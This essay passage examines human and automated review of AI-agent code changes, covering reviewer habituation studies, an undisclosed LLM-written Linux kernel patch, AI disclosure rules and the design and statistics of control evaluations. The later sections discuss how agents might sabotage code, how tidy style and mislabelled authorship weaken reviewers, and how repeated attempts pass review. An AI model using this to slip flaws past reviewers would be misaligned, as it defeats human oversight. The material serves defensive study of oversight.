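Figures from companies are less encouraging. Faros AI, which sells software for analysing developers' work, compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use, covering 22,000 developers. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* reports that with high use, 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review, and the median time in review was more than five times as long. These figures suggest that reviewers are falling behind, but they cover all pull requests rather than just those by agents, so they don't contradict the trend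 on GitHub.

Individual reviewers may also be getting less careful. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 agent pull requests during about seven months of 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on lines of code fell from 1.01 per review in people's earliest reviews to 0.79 in their latest. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

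Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, in which people look less hard after many uneventful reviews. That is plausible, but the falling number of comments is weaker evidence for it than they suggest. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong has little to write, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The agents all received updates during 2025, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), controlled for the date and size of each change and still found that approvals rose with experience. Its analysis of the comments' wording was less successful, partly because half of the comments were no longer than 11 words.

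Agarwal and colleagues see their result as the opposite of this one, but both could be right. More changes may now get a reviewer, while each reviewer approves more quickly. That would be a mixed result for catching sabotage, since a reviewer who expects nothing unusual is better than no reviewer, but possibly not by much.

### A kernel patch with an undisclosed author

At a conference in June 2025, the kernel developer Sasha Levin described a patch that had gone into Linux 6.15 under Levin's name. A language model had written all of it, including the description. Corbet (2025) reports in *Supporting kernel development with large language models* that Levin had reviewed and tested the patch.

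The patch replaced a hand-made table with the kernel's standard kind. It also dropped `__read_mostly`, a hint that the program reads some data much more often than it changes it. A reader of the article pointed this out in the comments the same day. The slip was minor, since the hint affects only speed, and another reader thought removing it might even be an improvement. But the patch's description didn't mention the removal, so it was evidently a mistake.

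The maintainer who had accepted the patch, commenting under the name nevets, learned from the article that a model had written it. The patch had looked to them like the output of some tool, and they had thought of asking about that but hadn't. They missed the lost marker because they believed Levin had written the patch and wouldn't have removed the marker without saying so. Had they known a model wrote it, they commented, "I would have taken a deeper look at it".

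The reviewer blamed the miss on trust in the author, an unusually direct explanation. Tidy style doesn't seem to have mattered much, since the patch looked machine-made. But the reviewer gave this explanation after the fact and may be overestimating what a deeper look would have found. Levin missed the same mistake despite knowing that a model had written the code and having written the kernel's standard table code.

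Readers disagreed about whether Levin should have disclosed using a model. One, drago01, argued that a model is just a tool, like an editor, and that review exists to check whether a patch is correct. Another, excors, replied that reviewers assume good faith and look for the errors that well-meaning people typically make. Models make different errors, such as writing a professional-looking, well-documented patch that relies on functions that don't exist. Drago01's argument would be convincing if reviewers caught nearly everything, but they don't, so it helps them to know what kind of mistake to look for.

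### Rules on disclosure

Kernel developers argued about LLM assistants through the summer of 2025. In Corbet's *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development* (2025), Al Viro calls the tools "a force multiplier" for people who already send machine-generated patches they don't understand. Mark Brown expects submitters to use the tools whatever the rules are, so he favors encouraging them to be honest about it.

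A maintainers' meeting late that year led to a policy that shipped with Linux 7.0, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Under the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, an AI agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, which contributors use to certify that they have the right to submit the code. The human submitter must review everything the model wrote and take full responsibility for it. The patch should also include the line "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model).

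That line used to name the model. In July 2026 Christian Brauner proposed shortening it because the kernel's history had started to work like free advertising for AI companies. He would have preferred to drop the requirement, since most people outside the core group of contributors "will just not disclose their usage of AI" (Brauner (2026), in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*). With the short version, reviewers would at least know to be careful. Corbet has also seen many patches that should have had the line but didn't, often because the senders seemed unaware of the rule. He noted in the discussion of Brauner's *[PATCH] coding-assistants* (2026) that at least one maintainer removed the lines before applying patches.

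One developer pointed out in reply to Corbet that people have a reason to leave the line out if it gets a patch treated more harshly.

Elsewhere, rules are new and vary a lot. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, searched the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub and found AI policies in 245 of them, about 12%. They added 36 from well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281:

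| What the policy does | Share of policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 83.3% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 14.9% |

Projects disagree on how contributors should disclose AI use. Some ask for a line in the commit message, while others forbid the line that certain agents add automatically. So even a contributor who wants to be open may break one project's rules by following another's.

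Disclosure rules help reviewers find honest mistakes, but they are a weak defence against sabotage because they depend on the contributor to comply. A company that runs its own agents doesn't have to rely on disclosure, since its systems can record which changes came from an agent. Requiring evidence is also more useful than requiring a label, because reviewers can check the evidence. Under the kernel's instructions, an AI assistant should try to reproduce any significant bug before fixing it, test the fix and state plainly what it couldn't test.

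How reviewers treat AI-written code still depends partly on whether they trust the person submitting it. In 2026 the kernel's memory-management developers received many AI-assisted patches from strangers and two large sets from established colleagues. The colleagues' patches got a rather different reception, according to *Two LLM-assisted memory-management patch sets*. This is reasonable if the colleagues checked the code as carefully as they would their own, but a maintainer usually can't tell whether they did.

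### What tidiness is worth when it costs nothing

A patch that followed a project's habits used to show that its author had spent time learning them. Corbet described a case that shows how this evidence can fail. A newcomer sent a lot of machine-generated documentation for the kernel's memory management and never answered the reviewers' sharp questions. Corbet thought someone who had written that many pages by hand would have cared enough to defend them.

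Tidy code is weaker evidence of a careful author when careless contributors can use a model to write it. As a hypothetical example, suppose half of a project's contributors are careful, and that 90% of careful contributors and 45% of careless ones send tidy patches. There is then a two in three chance that the author of a tidy patch was careful. If everyone starts using a model and 95% of patches from both groups are tidy, the chance falls to one in two, which is what a reviewer would have guessed without looking at the patch.

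That example is about how carefully the code was written. Tidy code was never strong evidence of good intent, because a saboteur could always copy the house style, and models make copying it easier.

Model developers also have a growing incentive to make their models follow coding conventions. In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind Devin, published FrontierCode, a set of coding tasks from real projects. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Introducing FrontierCode* that it is meant to measure whether a maintainer would merge the result. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent works alone on a single reported problem, and its patch is then graded using hidden tests and a list of criteria that the project's maintainers wrote. The criteria cover correct behaviour, the risk of breaking something else, clean style and adherence to the project's conventions.

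An earlier test by METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests. Agents from 2024 and 2025 wrote those patches and, unlike human contributors, couldn't revise them after feedback. The result shows that the agents' code didn't always meet the projects' standards, but not how often style was the reason.

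People seem to mistake tidiness for care. In *The Perfection Paradox* (2026), 16 experts tried to tell whether a person or an AI system had written an API specification, a document that sets out how other programs can use a service. Thirteen thought a person had written the AI's specification. Several cited its consistency as a sign of experienced craftsmanship, and one wrote that the attention to detail "felt very deliberate". The study was small and tested specifications rather than code. Some developers believe they can recognise AI-written code quickly. One quoted in *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) needed five minutes with a pull request of one or two thousand lines. These developers may be right about obvious cases, but they wouldn't notice their mistakes in the others.

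A good counterargument is that conventional-looking code is easier to review. In the comments on Corbet's August 2025 article, wtarreau saw no reason to reject a patch because an AI-assisted editor had formatted it, corrected the comments or helped choose sensible names, since all of that reduces the reviewer's effort. Google similarly argues that consistent style frees attention for what the code does.

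An experiment by Singh and colleagues gives this argument some support. They asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, and varied the code's complexity and whether the label named a person or an AI system as the author. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label had no clear effect, but that developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex. Complex code can be conventional, so this result isn't about style, but it does count against the idea that a project could make its reviewers more alert by tolerating code that is hard to read.

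Reviewers can value tidy code without trusting it. In the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 125 respondents (62.5%) described checking AI-written changes more deeply, for instance by running them or inspecting the tests, because such code can look clean and still be wrong.

### What a control evaluation is for

A control evaluation assumes that an AI system may be working against the people who use it, even if that is unlikely. Developers can't yet be confident about what a model is trying to do, but if their oversight would stop even an uncooperative system, they can rely less on having judged the system correctly.

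Testing whether reviewers would catch sabotage is different from testing whether a model is inclined to sabotage its work. If a model behaves well throughout a test of its inclinations, the reviewers have had nothing to catch, so the result is no evidence about the reviewers. Catching every planted flaw also doesn't show that the model is trustworthy. An organisation with good results on one test may be tempted to treat them as covering both.

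The organisers of a control evaluation give reviewers a mixture of harmful and harmless changes, record which are which, and make sure that nothing harmful reaches a real product. Then they count how many of each kind the reviewers flag and measure how long it takes. The reviewers can be people, language models, automatic checks or some combination, and it makes sense to test the combination that an organisation actually uses. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* cites work by He and colleagues reporting that automated review has already overtaken human review in projects that have adopted agents, so a test with only human reviewers would leave out much of the oversight in those projects.

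Unlike the kernel developers in the Minnesota experiment, staff who review agents' work can agree to such tests in advance.

### How to read the results

Reviewers often know they are being tested, as the Pvote reviewers did. Their detection rate in the test is then probably close to the best they could do, and their rate in ordinary work could be much lower.

Telling reviewers only that an AI wrote the code might also change the result. Rahman and colleagues asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries the same questions about pull requests by people and by AI. About 65% said they initially trusted the AI pull requests less, and 61% wanted more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts, 19.4% would block a change by a person and 43.9% would block one by AI.

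People may not act as they say they would. Authorship labels made no clear difference to the developers Singh and colleagues tested, and an earlier experiment with 37 students, also described by Rahman and colleagues, found only a small drop in acceptance when the label named a machine. Still, a test that labels every change as AI-written may overstate how well reviewers would do in a project where half the contributors don't disclose their use of AI, like the one whose maintainer accepted Levin's patch.

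Planted flaws can also differ from the flaws that matter. Testers can only plant flaws they think of, and they tend to choose ones that are easy to describe and score. The Minnesota researchers had trouble even with that, since one of their four planted flaws turned out to be harmless and a reviewer disputed another. Flaws planted by a person may resemble human mistakes more than a model's, and if a model supplies the flaws, a newer model may produce different ones. A high detection rate is good evidence that reviewers catch flaws like those in the test, but rather weak evidence that they catch others.

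The same caution applies to any check fitted to known cases, as Wheeler's was to the contest entries. An organisation that improves its instructions to reviewers after each round of testing needs to keep some cases back and use them once, at the end. Those cases are no longer new after people have seen them and made further changes.

A detection rate can also rise because reviewers have started to object to everything. If 43.9% of reviewers block a doubtful AI-written change, they will stop some sabotage, and a good deal of harmless work as well. Suppose an organisation compares two ways of reviewing its agents' changes, of which there are 200 a week:

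| | Quick review | Slow review |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws caught | 24 of 30 (80%) | 27 of 30 (90%) |
| Harmless changes blocked | 2% | 30% |
| Time for each change | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| Reviewers' time each week | 67 hours | 400 hours |
| Harmless changes blocked each week | About 4 | About 60 |

The slow review would look better if the organisation published only the detection rates, but its three extra catches out of 30 could easily be luck. It would also need ten full-time reviewers instead of two, and would hold up nearly a third of the agents' useful work. Reviewers under that much pressure would probably start to cut corners, and the 90% detection rate wouldn't last. The slow review may still be right for a few changes, such as those to login code.

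### Catching 30 out of 30

Suppose reviewers catch all 30 of the flaws in a test. The natural conclusion is that they hardly ever miss one, but 30 is a small number. If reviewers miss a share *m* of such flaws, and each flaw is an independent trial, they catch all 30 with probability (1 − *m*)³⁰:

| True miss rate | Chance of catching all 30 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 74% |
| 5% | 21% |
| 9.5% | 5% |
| 20% | 0.1% |

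A team that misses one flaw in 20 would still catch 30 out of 30 about a fifth of the time. Statisticians usually set the upper limit on a team's miss rate, *m*, at the value that would produce a perfect score only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *m*)³⁰ equal to 0.05 gives *m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/30), or about 0.095. So after 30 catches out of 30, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10% at 95% confidence.

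When reviewers miss nothing, dividing three by the number of trials approximates the upper limit on their miss rate. For 30 flaws this gives 10%, close to the exact limit of 9.5%. If reviewers miss one of the 30, the limit rises to about 15%. To bring it below 1%, they would have to catch 299 flaws out of 299. Reviewers refused all three faulty Minnesota patches, but that result is consistent with a miss rate as high as 63%.

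Real tests are often weaker than this because the trials aren't independent. If the organisers have three ideas for flaws and write ten versions of each, a reviewer who understands one version will probably catch the other nine, so the test is closer to three trials than to 30. Using the same two or three reviewers throughout causes a similar problem. The calculation also covers only the kinds of flaw in the test, so adding more trials of those kinds doesn't show whether reviewers would catch others.

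The harm from a 9.5% miss rate would depend on what happens after a catch. If one catch leads the organisation to stop the agent and re-examine its earlier changes, an agent that attempts sabotage twice has a less than 1% chance of getting both attempts past the reviewers (0.095 × 0.095). But reviewers may take the flaw for an honest mistake, ask for a correction and move on, and then the agent can keep trying. With 20 attempts, about two would get through. Honest mistakes are so common that reviewers will treat most catches this way. A test should therefore record both whether reviewers find a flaw and what they do afterwards.

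### Varying only the style

None of this measures how much conventional style affects what reviewers catch. To isolate this, researchers would need to put the same flaw into two versions of a change that behave identically, one that follows the project's conventions and one that doesn't. They would randomly assign comparable reviewers to the versions and tell both groups the same thing about the author and the purpose of the review. Any difference in detection beyond chance would then come from the style. Researchers would also need to include harmless changes in both styles, because reviewers might object more often to unconventional code even when it has no flaw, and that would look like better detection.

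The hardest part would be making the two versions about equally easy to understand, because unconventional code usually takes longer to read, as the averaging programs from 1983 showed. If reviewers missed more flaws in the untidy version, they might have been confused rather than less alert, so researchers would want to measure understanding separately.

Such an experiment would need more people than most earlier ones, but still a feasible number. If reviewers found the flaw 60% of the time in one version and 45% in the other, and each person reviewed one flawed change, researchers would need about 170 people per group, or 340 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Braz and colleagues had about 150 people in each of their experiments. Singh and colleagues had 385, which would have been enough.

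Rahman and colleagues compare their survey with eight earlier studies of trust in AI-generated code and how people review it. None of the eight kept a flaw the same while varying only how conventional the code looked. The experiment by Singh and colleagues comes closest, but it varied complexity. The studies of language models as reviewers changed the text around the code instead. Someone may have made this comparison in a study not covered here, but researchers in the field don't seem to rely on it.

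If people caught fewer flaws in conventional code than in unconventional code, an organisation would have a reason to pick some conventional-looking changes at random for close review instead of relying on reviewers' instincts. If they caught more, strict style rules for agents would be an easy way to improve oversight.
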